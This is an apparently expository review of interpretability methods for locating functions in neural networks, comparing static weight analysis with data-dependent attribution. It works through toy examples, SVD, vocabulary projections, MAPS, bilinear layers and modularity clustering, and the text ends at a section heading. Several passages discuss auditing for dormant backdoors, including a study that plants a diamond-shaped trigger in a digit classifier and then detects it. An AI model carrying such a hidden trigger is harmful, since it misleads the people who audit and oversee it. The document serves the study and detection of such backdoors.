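# Static weight analysis and data-dependent attribution for locating functions in neural networks

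## What does it mean to locate a function in a neural network?

Locating a function in a neural network means finding which parts of the network carry out a particular behavior, such as completing a surname or refusing a request. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal workings. A network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, using weights and activations. The weights are multipliers set during training, and they stay the same for every input once training ends. The activations are intermediate results that the network computes anew for each input.

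Researchers locate functions in a neural network in two main ways. Static weight analysis looks for structure in the weights without running any data through the network. Data-dependent attribution runs the network on particular inputs and measures how much each part contributes to the output, either by intervening on the part or by taking a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the part's activation changes. Many useful methods combine the two, taking candidates from the weights and using data to find, calibrate or filter them. The candidates are components, a term used loosely here for a neuron, an attention head, a direction or a piece of a weight matrix. The choice of approach matters most to an auditor who suspects a behavior that no test input has yet triggered.

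### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. Each token position then has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the previous layers have added. An unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities of the next token.

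Attention heads move information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that separate products of weights determine where a head takes information from and what it carries across. The QK matrix (query weights times key weights) determines how strongly one position attends to another, given what the residual stream holds at each. The OV matrix (value weights times output weights) determines what the head adds at the destination once it attends.

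In very small models, this split makes a head readable from its weights. Elhage and colleagues took models with a single attention layer, expanded each head's QK and OV matrices into token-by-token matrices over the vocabulary, and read off which triples of tokens the head favors. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay", because the two matrices cannot represent the three-way combination. Researchers can predict this error without running the model. A drawback is the size of the expanded matrices. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the expanded OV matrix of one head has about 2.5 billion entries.

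The other kind of layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately, and its units are neurons. A neuron multiplies the residual stream by a vector of input weights, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result through an activation function. The simplest, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then scales its vector of output weights by its activation and adds it to the stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, that modern models often use a gated variant with an extra matrix of input weights. Gated neurons rarely output exactly zero, so saying that one "never fires" usually means that its activation stays close to zero.

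Because all components read from and add to the same stream, we can multiply one component's output weights by a later component's input weights, even when many layers separate them. The product, called a virtual weight, measures how strongly the later component reads what the earlier one adds, ignoring the rescaling that each layer applies to the stream before using it. For two neurons, the virtual weight is the dot product of two vectors. It exists for every such pair, including pairs that are never active on the same text, so some virtual weights are interference weights, which are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior on its data.

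### Why a neuron is often the wrong unit

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding MLP layers contain a hundred neurons for every residual stream dimension, so the neurons have to share those dimensions.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to squeeze a set of features, meaning properties of the input, through a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually all present kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely present, the network stored extra ones in directions that were no longer all perpendicular, for instance by pointing two features in opposite directions, an arrangement called superposition.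 A space with many dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost perpendicular. Because they are not exactly perpendicular, one active feature looks like faint activity in others, but a ReLU with a negative bias can filter out small amounts of this interference.

The same mechanism would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features. This complicates both approaches to locating functions. The neuron's weights mix the contributions of several functions, so a large weight could belong to any of them, and ablating the neuron (removing it or fixing its output at a constant) disturbs them all.

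One response is to look for better units. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained a transcoder, a wider substitute for an MLP layer, to match the layer's output while keeping few of the transcoder's units active. Each unit, called a transcoder feature, has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. In a blind check of 50 random features from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, the researchers judged 41 interpretable.

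What makes transcoders relevant here is how the connections between features factor. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one, at the same token, is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector).

Only the activation depends on the input; the dot product is a virtual weight that stays the same for every text. Dunefsky and colleagues give an example of why this is useful. Suppose that patching on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. This doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without activating it. Testing more sentences helps only with the cases they contain. The virtual weights show every earlier feature with a strong direct connection to the later one, whether or not it has been tested.

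They also multiplied a feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix of GPT-2 small, which gives each token's direct effect on that feature. The top tokens for one feature included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski". This calculation used no text, but the transcoder had learned its features from the layer's activations on a corpus, so the method is partly static and partly data-dependent. A behavior absent from the corpus may have no feature of its own.

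### Three questions under one word

People say they have "located" a function when they have answered quite different questions:

- which parts *could* produce the behavior on some input;
- which parts *do* produce it on the inputs at hand;
- which parts store what training *added*.

A network small enough to check by hand shows how far apart the answers can be. It has five inputs, x1 to x5, each 0 or 1, and three hidden units:

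h1 = ReLU(x1)
h2 = ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1)
h3 = ReLU(x4 + x5 − 3)

The output is h1 + 5 h2 + 8 h3. In ordinary data, x2 and x3 are never both 1.

| Unit | Output weight | Effect of patching on ordinary data | Largest contribution over all 32 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| h3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking units by the size of their output weights gives the order h3, h2, h1. Activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run into another and measures the change in output, gives an effect of 1 for h1 and 0 for h2 and h3. On ordinary data h2 and h3 are zero in every run, so copying their activations changes nothing.

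But only h2 can ever affect the output. It is a dormant rule that adds 5 to the output when x2 and x3 are both 1, swamping the network's normal behavior. h3 activates only if x4 + x5 exceeds 3, and the sum is never more than 2, so h3 does nothing despite having the largest weight in the network. Neither ranking reveals this difference. Weight size puts h3 above h2, and patching gives both a score of zero. Combining the rankings doesn't help, because both units have large weights and no measured effect. Multiplying by the size of the input weights doesn't help either, because it is the same for both units.

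An upper bound on each unit's total input does separate them. The bound is the sum of the unit's positive input weights and its bias. It is 1 for h1, 1 for h2 and −1 for h3, so h3's total can't exceed zero. This calculation uses no data, only the weights, the biases and the fact that no input exceeds 1. If inputs could go up to 2, h3 could reach 1 and contribute 8.

Asking what training added gives yet another answer. Suppose a developer made this network by fine-tuning (training further) an earlier one that was identical except for an output weight of 0 on h2. Subtracting the old weights from the new leaves a single 5, at h2, which locates the dormant rule. Audits for backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular input condition activates, often start from this idea. However, the method requires the earlier network and shows only what training changed. If fine-tuning had raised the weight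 on h3 instead, the subtraction would have identified h3 just as clearly, even though h3 cannot fire.

Even an answer to the "do" question can be incomplete. Interventions of this kind establish which units are necessary, but not whether those units are sufficient or whether the search missed others, as *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also distinguish finding where a network holds some information, or where an intervention has the most influence, from explaining how the network computes it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) raises the worry that a variable found inside a network may exist only on the narrow range of inputs used to find it. More powerful search tools make this problem worse because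 they can overfit.

### Dormant or dead in real models

The toy network's ambiguity also occurs in large models. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text and code through OPT, a family of ReLU-based models from Meta. In some early layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of the neurons never activated. The researchers offered two explanations, both consistent with their data: either these neurons can never activate, like h3, or they respond to patterns too rare to have appeared, like h2.

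An attention head's apparent importance can also depend on the text used to test it. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found that head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B is dormant on Wikipedia text but active on GitHub code. According to *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025), zeroing a head that is dormant on Wikipedia doesn't change the model's loss there, so an ablation study limited to encyclopedia articles would miss the head's function. The 2024 paper also reproduced the effect in a one-layer transformer. The model had to predict each character from a fixed table of probabilities, except after "t", "e" or a space, when it had to copy the character before that one. Removing its attention head ruined the copying but didn't affect the other predictions.

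In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) bounded every unit of small image classifiers, as in the toy, in order to delete units that provably never matter. They call a unit like h3, whose output is zero for every valid input, "stably inactive." In the first layer, the check is nearly as easy as in the toy. In later layers, a unit's inputs are the outputs of earlier units, and only some combinations of those can occur, so Serra and colleagues encoded the whole network as an optimization problem with an on/off variable for each unit.

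Proving that a unit is dead takes much more computation than proving that it isn't, because it means ruling out every input rather than finding one that activates the unit. Serra and colleagues therefore ran the training set through the network first to settle the easy cases, and used the solver for the rest. Their method handled networks of five layers with 100 units each, or two layers with 800, within minutes. A large language model is far larger than that, and its valid inputs are all the token sequences that fit in its context.

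### From no data to chosen inputs

Existing methods can be ordered by how much data they need and where they use it. Exact bounds are near the no-data end because computing them requires a description of the valid inputs but no samples.

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) is also at that end. It presents a method for CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. The method splits each attention head's OV matrix into its main input and output directions, then describes each direction as a combination of a few concepts from a fixed list. The method uses no images, whereas an earlier method for the same heads had to collect activations over a large image dataset. Gentile and colleagues note that how much a direction contributes also depends on the attention scores and on how well the input matches the head's input directions, so their results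 describe what a head could do rather than what it does.

Magnitude analysis, which ranks components by size, can be static or data-dependent. Ranking the rows of a weight matrix by their norms doesn't require running the model, while ranking neurons by how strongly they activate requires a dataset, and the choice of dataset affects the ranking. Zhang and colleagues apply the method to "both static parameters and dynamic representations", but then describe its scope as data-dependent. A longer version of their survey is more careful and restricts that label to dynamic quantities. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) is similarly inconsistent. It describes weights-based methods as an attempt to remove the dependence on data, so that explanations hold for unfamiliar inputs, but includes automatic circuit searches that need specific datasets.

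Several methods fall in the middle of the scale, including transcoder connections and WeightLens, which Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Insights* to interpret learned features from their weights. WeightLens matched or beat existing methods on features that don't depend on context. To study interactions between components, the same researchers added CircuitLens, which uses activations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) relies more on data. It studies models trained with most weights forced to zero, leaving tens of thousands nonzero. The researchers use a language model to generate a hypothesis about when each remaining weight should be active, then test the hypothesis on text that wasn't used to generate it.

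At the far end are ablation, activation patching, gradient scores and probing, which trains a small classifier to read a property off the activations. These methods all depend fully on the chosen inputs. Zhang and colleagues note, in discussing activation rankings, that if the dataset fails to elicit a behavior, the components responsible for it stay dormant. The same problem applies to every method at this end of the scale. In the toy network, for example, h2 stays dormant on every ordinary input.

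## What can weight size, singular vectors and vocabulary projections show?

The simplest static method ranks components by the size of their weights. For an MLP neuron, size usually means the norm (length) of its input or output weight vector, each of which is a row or column of one of the layer's matrices. An analyst can compute these norms for a large model in seconds. But the norms depend partly on how the network happens to split a calculation between two matrices, and that split has no effect on the network's behavior.

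### Why raw size is ambiguous

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by 10 makes its activation ten times larger, because ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z). If its output weights are also divided by 10, its contribution to the residual stream does not change.

| Neuron | Input norm | Output norm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A, rescaled | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 |

A has the larger output norm before the change, and B has the larger one afterwards. Ranking by input norm gives the opposite order both times. The same kind of change can also create or remove an outlier, a single weight far larger than those around it.

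Gated neurons multiply two branches together. The activation function on one branch usually rules out exact rescaling there, but the other branch is linear, so its weights can be scaled up and the neuron's output weights scaled down by the same factor without changing the function. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) point out that comparing raw weight matrices is a poor test of whether two networks compute the same function, because rescaling or reordering the neurons changes the matrices but not the function.

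Weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights, partly limits this problem during training. It pushes a ReLU neuron's two norms toward each other, because for a fixed product the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. Analysts can also rank neurons by the product of the norms, which rescaling doesn't change. But the product still doesn't measure importance, since h3 in the toy network above has the largest product and can never fire.

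Weight size is also an inconsistent guide in a real model. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) examined the neurons with the largest output norms in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. On 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text, it measured the share of each MLP layer's squared output length that lay along these neurons' output vectors, beyond the share a random direction would capture. This excess averaged 1.8% per neuron in layer 12, 0.1% in layers 6 and 18, and close to zero in the last layer.

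Attention heads have even more freedom than neurons. A head's value matrix W_V maps the residual stream into a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and its output matrix W_O maps the result back. For any invertible matrix R of that small size,

(W_V R)(R⁻¹ W_O) = W_V W_O.

R can stretch, rotate or mix the head's internal dimensions without changing what the head does, so the norms and individual columns of W_V mean little on their own. The same is true of the query and key matrices. Analysts therefore work with the OV and QK products, which stay fixed under all such changes. However, many current models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so they have a different QK product for every distance between two tokens.

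### Singular vectors

A matrix such as an OV product still has millions of entries. Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks it into simple pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. A small example is the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), which turns the input (x1, x2) into the output (3x1, 4x1 + 5x2).

- The input (1, 1) gives (3, 9), which is about 6.7 times as long.
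- The input (1, −1) gives (3, −1), which is about 2.2 times as long.

The two inputs are perpendicular, and so are the two outputs. Scaled to length 1, they are the singular vectors, and 6.7 and 2.2 are the singular values. The matrix stretches no input direction more than the first or less than the second. Every other input is a mixture of these two, so the pieces describe the matrix completely. For an OV matrix, each piece pairs a direction the head can read with the direction it writes in response, and the pieces are ordered from largest singular value to smallest.

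SVD has two mathematical limitations. If two singular values are equal, their singular vectors can be any perpendicular pair in the plane they span, and if the values are nearly equal, a tiny change to the weights can rotate the vectors by a large angle. Singular vectors must also be perpendicular, but a model that stores features in superposition uses directions that are not. For example, if a head reads two features whose directions are 40 degrees apart, no two singular vectors can match both.

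Small singular values can matter as well as large ones. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compared the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with those expected of a purely random matrix. Some types of matrix had singular values close to this random baseline, while others clearly differed from it. The differences appeared among both the smallest and largest singular values, and the corresponding singular vectors overlapped with the main directions of the model's activations. Keeping only the few directions with the largest singular values may therefore discard learned structure.

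Manvi and Tajreen also tested singular vectors on Gemma. In all five layers for which they list results, the top singular vectors of the MLP output matrix each captured 1.2% to 1.6% of the layer's output on average. Ranking by norm was less consistent, doing better in layer 12 and worse in the other four. They still consider SVD of the whole matrix a poor summary, because splitting the matrix into blocks of columns and decomposing each block gave directions that captured 12% of the output on average in layer 12.

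However, this average is higher when many of the directions are nearly the same. At the default settings, the comparison uses 36 directions. Shares along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 100%, so 36 singular vectors of one matrix can't average more than 2.8%. Thirty-six directions at 12% each add up to over 400%, which is possible only if many blocks give nearly the same direction. The singular vectors' shares add up to about half of what the layer wrote, which is respectable for 36 directions out of 2,304.

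Researchers often use data to select among the singular vectors. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) decomposed every attention head and MLP layer into singular directions, then trained a mask with one number between 0 and 1 for each direction. The training kept the model's predictions on a task close to the original while pushing as many mask values as possible toward zero. This mixed method takes its candidate directions from the weights and uses the task's examples to select among them. They found that one head already known for copying names held several overlapping subfunctions along different singular directions. In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) similarly split the MLP layers of GPT-2 models into pairs of "detector" and "effector" directions, then measured each pair's direct contribution to predictions.

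### Reading directions as words

Analysts use vocabulary projection to label a direction in the residual stream. They multiply the direction by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the model's final vector, and read the highest-scoring tokens. Zhang and colleagues list what analysts currently apply it to, including the residual stream itself, the outputs of attention heads, neurons and learned features. The projection is static when the direction comes from the weights and data-dependent when the direction is an activation from a particular run.

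Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the static version to all the main weight matrices of GPT-2 medium, leaving out biases and layer normalization. They turned a head's OV and QK matrices into token-by-token tables, as Elhage and colleagues had done for models with only attention layers. They also tried to transfer a skill between models by translating a movie-review classifier's weights into vocabulary terms and from there into a second model not trained on the task. The result reached 70% accuracy in 30% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Vocabulary projections therefore capture some real information about the weights, but not reliably enough to rebuild the function.

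Also in 2022, Millidge and Black projected the singular vectors of attention and MLP matrices onto the vocabulary and had a language model label the resulting lists of tokens. Many of the lists were easy to read. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) suggests a reason. It derives approximate formulas for the weights of attention models from the main terms of their training gradients, and these formulas combine simple statistics of the training text, such as which token tends to follow which and which tokens are interchangeable. If this explanation is right, readable clusters should appear wherever training has left associations between words, so a readable list is weak evidence that the model uses the corresponding singular vector for a particular job.

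A better test is to push the model along a direction and see whether the tokens predicted by the projection become more likely. Manvi and Tajreen did this with the directions from their blocks, and compared the change in next-token scores with the vocabulary projection. For MLP directions in the first six layers, the rank correlation was between −0.03 and 0.07, so the projection barely predicted the effect. The correlation rose unevenly with depth and reached 0.91 in the last layer. This makes sense because many later layers transform an early layer's output before the model produces its next-token scores.

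Gentile and colleagues provide stronger evidence that static labels can identify directions that affect a model's predictions, at least in the last four layers of CLIP's image model. They label each vector with several concepts, which avoids errors such as reducing "a red apple" to "red" or "apple". They set to zero the singular values of all vectors whose concepts described backgrounds, then tested the edited model on photographs of birds against the wrong habitat. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, while removing the same number of singular values at random lowered it to 45.1%. The earlier activation-based method, which removes whole heads, reached 68.0%. The edit required no images, but it did require knowing in advance that backgrounds were the problem.

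### MAPS: searching every head for a relation

A list of output tokens doesn't show which input leads to them. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, introduced a method called MAPS that keeps the two together. For each head, it computes

M = E W_VO U,

where E is the embedding matrix, W_VO is the OV matrix and U is the unembedding matrix. Row s of M shows how strongly the head would raise the score of every token if it attended to a position that held only token s. In five of the six models they studied, Elhelo and Geva first passed the embeddings through the model's first MLP layer, since later heads receive the stream after that layer has changed it. This step runs a small part of the model on single tokens, but it requires no text.

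To search for a relation such as country to capital, they wrote a list of token pairs, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). A head's relation score is

φ = (pairs (s, t) where t is among the k highest entries in row s) / (all pairs in the list).

They set k to 10 for most relations and to 25 for the Llama-3.1 models, which have a larger vocabulary. They counted a head as implementing the relation if it scored at least 15%. Their list for the Pythia models has 32 countries, so a head needs at least five correct capitals to qualify. The best head in Pythia 12B gets 31 right.

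Although the 15% threshold sounds low, random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real OV matrices rarely passed it. In five models, none passed for any relation. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 passed, compared with 250 real heads.

Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations in six models (GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B). The relations covered facts, grammar, translation and simple operations such as finding a word's first letter. To check whether the static scores matched the heads' behavior, they ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and projected each head's output onto the vocabulary. They then computed the same score from these outputs and correlated it with the static score across heads.

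In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 for 16 of the 19 relations that could be tested, when each head was forced to attend only to the word in question. Two of the exceptions, matching products to companies and occupations to workplaces, had correlations of 0.46 and 0.44. No head in the model scored above 0.18 on either, so there may have been little to detect. The third exception, finding a word's last letter, had a correlation of 0.67, which fell to 0.36 when the heads could attend to the whole prompt. For most other relations, the correlation changed much less in context, although in Pythia 12B it dropped from 0.86 to 0.57 for copying names.

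These correlations are less impressive than they look, because both scores use the same OV and unembedding matrices. When a head attends only to the word itself, the correlation mainly tests whether the word's embedding is a reasonable substitute for the residual stream many layers later. For most relations it is, which is useful to know but doesn't show that the model relies on these heads.

The removal test addresses that question. Elhelo and Geva set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads for a relation to zero at the last position of a prompt such as "The capital of France is", then measured accuracy. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

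| Relation | Accuracy before | Random heads removed | Relation heads removed | Other tasks, before and after removing relation heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 95% | 0% | 89% → 90% |
| Country to language | 100% | 96% | 8% | 89% → 89% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 82% | 20% | 92% → 63% |
| Copying | 100% | 100% | 68% | 95% → 88% |

Removing the heads for capitals completely eliminated the model's ability on that task without hurting other tasks. The heads for comparatives evidently have other functions too. Drops in the Llama-3.1 models were often smaller, though in 9 of 11 relations they still exceeded both the random and the other-task baselines. The test could remove up to 150 heads at once from Pythia 12B, even though only 31 pass the 15% threshold for capitals, so it shows that the high-scoring heads matter as a group but not that each one does.

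In two smaller GPT-2 models, MAPS also picked out the known heads for copying names and recalling capitals, plus 71 others with similar mappings. Earlier studies, which ran the models on particular tasks, hadn't reported these 71 heads. They may be active on other prompts or may never contribute much, and we can't determine which from the OV matrix.

### What an OV table leaves out

MAPS doesn't use the QK matrix, so it can't show where a head attends in context. A head that can turn "France" into "Paris" but attends to country names only after a certain phrase would have the same table as a head that always attends to them. An auditor using only MAPS would therefore miss the phrase, which is the important part for an audit.

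The table also covers only the direct path from one head to the output. A head might write a signal that means nothing as a token but that a later MLP layer turns into a word. This is probably one reason Elhelo and Geva found few classifiable heads in early layers. They also note that some functions, such as those involving idioms or a token's position, can't be expressed as pairs of single tokens.

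Elhelo and Geva's second procedure starts from the head, so it can find some relations that nobody thought to list. It finds the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV matrix stretches most, lists the five strongest outputs for each, and asks GPT-4o whether there is a pattern. GPT-4o described one in 62% of 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, including a head that extends periods of time (day to month, month to year, year to decade). Human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern was present in 80% of the cases they checked. The procedure could reveal an unexpected function only if that function dominates the head, because one odd mapping among thousands of ordinary ones is unlikely to reach the top 30.

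### Bilinear layers, which the weights describe exactly

MLP layers are harder to read than OV matrices because an activation function sits between their input and output weights. We can project each neuron's weights onto the vocabulary, but no single matrix describes what the layer does to every input. One response is to change the architecture. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied layers that use a gated design without the activation function:

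g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each output is now a weighted sum of products of two inputs. For any output direction there is a symmetric matrix Q, computed from the weights alone, such that the output is xᵀQx for every possible x. The eigenvectors vᵢ of Q, with their eigenvalues λᵢ, split this into separate terms:

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

The product x1·x2 works like an AND gate when the inputs are 0 or 1. It equals ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)². If only one input is 1, the two terms cancel. If both are 1, the second term is 0 and the first is 1.

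In this form, the dormant rule in the toy network would be the term 5·x2·x3. It would appear in Q as 2.5 in row 2, column 3 and in row 3, column 2, even if the two inputs never occurred together in any data. With a ReLU layer, we had to compute a bound to distinguish this rule from a dead unit.

Pearce and colleagues trained small bilinear networks to classify handwritten digits. Only a few eigenvalues per digit were large, and many of the matching eigenvectors looked like pen strokes. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors barely reduced accuracy. In networks trained without regularization, some eigenvectors were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting that was visible without running any test images. The researchers also trained a bilinear network on a task from an interpretability challenge, in which a classifier's labels depend on similarity to a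 secret target image. The network's main eigenvector was the target image, which earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint to find.

Their language example has the same structure as the AND gate. In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, one output feature responds when a negation such as "not" coincides with a feature that promotes negative words. The output feature then promotes words like "good". Its matrix has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). When the feature is active, the two corresponding terms predict its activation with a correlation of 0.66. Pearce and colleagues describe this example as cherry-picked, but two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 for most features in the models they tested.

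The method needs an output direction to explain, and choosing one can require data. In a shallow network, the directions can come from the unembedding matrix. In deeper networks, Pearce and colleagues used features learned from the model's activations on a corpus, so the method, like transcoders, has a blind spot for behaviors absent from the corpus.

Depth creates a second difficulty, because one bilinear layer is a polynomial of degree 2 but a stack of ten has degree 1,024, with far too many terms to write out. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare two bilinear models without expanding the polynomials, by computing a similarity score one layer at a time. The score equals 1 only if the two functions are the same up to a positive scale factor. To test it, they planted a backdoor in a classifier of house-number digits by stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and relabeling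 them as "9". They used the score to detect the change and trace it to the output for "9", whereas comparisons based on clean images or raw weights missed it. The method requires a copy of the model from before the change. The score also equals an average over random Gaussian inputs, so a behavior that affects few of those inputs would barely change it.

The main obstacle for auditors is that the leading models don't use bilinear layers. Switching to them seems to hurt performance only modestly. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, an online essay, reports that language models with 500 million parameters and bilinear MLP and attention layers needed about 4% more training data to match ordinary ones, with a personal estimate of 15% worse to 10% better. For ordinary transformers, *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes TensorLens, which represents the whole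 model as a single tensor, but the tensor is different for every input, so the analysis isn't static.

Another option is to convert an existing model. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) shows that fine-tuning can replace a language model's usual activation function with a bilinear one and reach the loss expected of a model trained that way from the start. However, an auditor who converted a suspect model would be inspecting different weights, and a dormant behavior might not survive the conversion even if the loss on ordinary text matched.

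## Does the pattern of connections show which parts work together?

Most functions need several components working together, but the methods in the previous section examine one matrix or layer at a time. To look for groups of components, researchers can treat the network as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and search for clusters of nodes with strong connections to one another. They hope that each cluster carries out its own function.

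### From weights to clusters

In the simplest graph, each neuron is a node, and the edge between two neurons in adjacent layers is the absolute value of the weight joining them. Taking absolute values hides whether a connection excites or suppresses a neuron, and rescaling a neuron changes its edges but not the network's behavior. The graph also leaves out biases, which we needed to tell the dormant h2 from the dead h3 in the toy network.

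Spectral clustering then divides the graph where its connections are weakest:

1. Give each node a number so that strongly connected nodes get similar numbers. The numbers must balance around zero, which rules out giving every node the same one. An eigenvector of a matrix built from the edges supplies them.
2. To find more than two clusters, take further eigenvectors, so that each node has several coordinates.
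3. Group the nodes whose coordinates are close together.

In a graph of two triangles joined by a single edge, the nodes of one triangle get the values 1, 1 and 0.59, and those of the other get −0.59, −1 and −1. Splitting the nodes at zero therefore separates the triangles.

Modularity, usually written Q, measures how good a division is. For each cluster, it compares the share of edges that fall inside the cluster with the share expected if the edges were random but each node kept the same number of them:

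Q = sum over clusters of [edges inside / all edges − (edge ends in the cluster / all edge ends)²].

Each triangle has 3 of the 7 edges and half of the edge ends, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36. Putting all six nodes in one cluster would give 0.

### The same clustering on weights and on activations

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) clustered the neurons of image classifiers using two kinds of graph. The first linked neurons by their weights and needed no data. The second linked each pair of neurons by the squared rank correlation of their activations over a set of images.

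To test the clusters, they split each one by layer, removed each resulting group of neurons separately, and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. They compared this drop with the drops from removing 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They also generated an image that activated each group as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly activate a whole group, the neurons in that group probably respond to related features.

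For each network, they summarized the results in a Fisher statistic. They ranked every group against its random counterparts, expressed the rank as a fraction p (low if the group beat most of them), and averaged −log p over the groups. Random groups would give about 0.98, and a higher value means that unusually many groups ranked near the top. These are the results from clustering each network as a whole:

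| Network | Accuracy drop, weights | Accuracy drop, activations | Image score, weights | Image score, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, handwritten digits | 2.13 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| VGG, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.46 | 2.34 |
| VGG-16, large photographs (ImageNet) | 2.54 | 1.89 | 1.72 | 1.82 |

Hod and colleagues thought that clustering on weights might do worse than clustering on activations, but they found no clear difference overall. The CIFAR-10 network looks like an exception. Its activation clusters had much better image scores than its weight clusters, and the gap widened when the researchers clustered the network layer by layer, with activations scoring 2.67 and weights scoring 1.00, which is about chance. Even where the scores were similar, the two methods could have grouped different neurons.

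A high Fisher statistic can come from a few very important groups. On average, the clusters were less important than random groups in 13 of the 20 combinations of network and clustering method. In all 20, removing a cluster spread the damage more evenly across classes, on average, than removing a random group did, so an analyst couldn't expect to find a cluster that specializes in one class, such as dogs, this way.

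These were small vision networks by current standards. Researchers have since examined more closely whether separate modules specialize at all, and have clustered the attention heads of language models.

### Separate modules need not specialize

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built clusters into their networks, so they did not have to find them. Each network had two fully connected modules of 25 neurons each. In each direction between the modules, a fraction p of the 625 possible connections was present. Each module saw one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each module could therefore recognize its own digit and needed only one bit of information from the other module.

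For these networks, Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)), which can't exceed 0.5. The modules specialized only weakly even when Q was above 0.4. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to about 69 connections each way between modules, far more than are needed to carry one bit. Specialization rose sharply only near the maximum, where a single connection each way gives a Q of 0.498. Three measures showed this pattern: how well a classifier could read each digit from a module, how much ablating the module hurt recognition of each digit, and how closely the module's activations followed each digit.

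Béna and Goodman then varied the setup to see what makes modules specialize:

- **Scarce resources.** When each module saw only its own digit, the number of connections between modules mattered most. When both saw both digits, specialization was weaker and depended mainly on module size, appearing once a module was too small to recognize both digits.
- **Separable inputs.** Modules didn't specialize if the two digits were usually the same. They specialized more when their inputs came from different sets of letters.
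- **Output layout.** A five-neuron bottleneck before the output increased specialization, as did a shared output layer.

The heads in a transformer layer all read from the same residual stream, so their situation is closer to the case where both modules received both digits. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring from connections which heads work together, although results from 50-neuron networks may not carry over to large models.

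Specialization also changed during a single run. It dropped as soon as the modules exchanged information over many connections, and when only one digit was visible, both modules began to specialize in it. The weights stayed the same throughout, so a graph of the weights could not have shown these changes.

### Connections between attention heads

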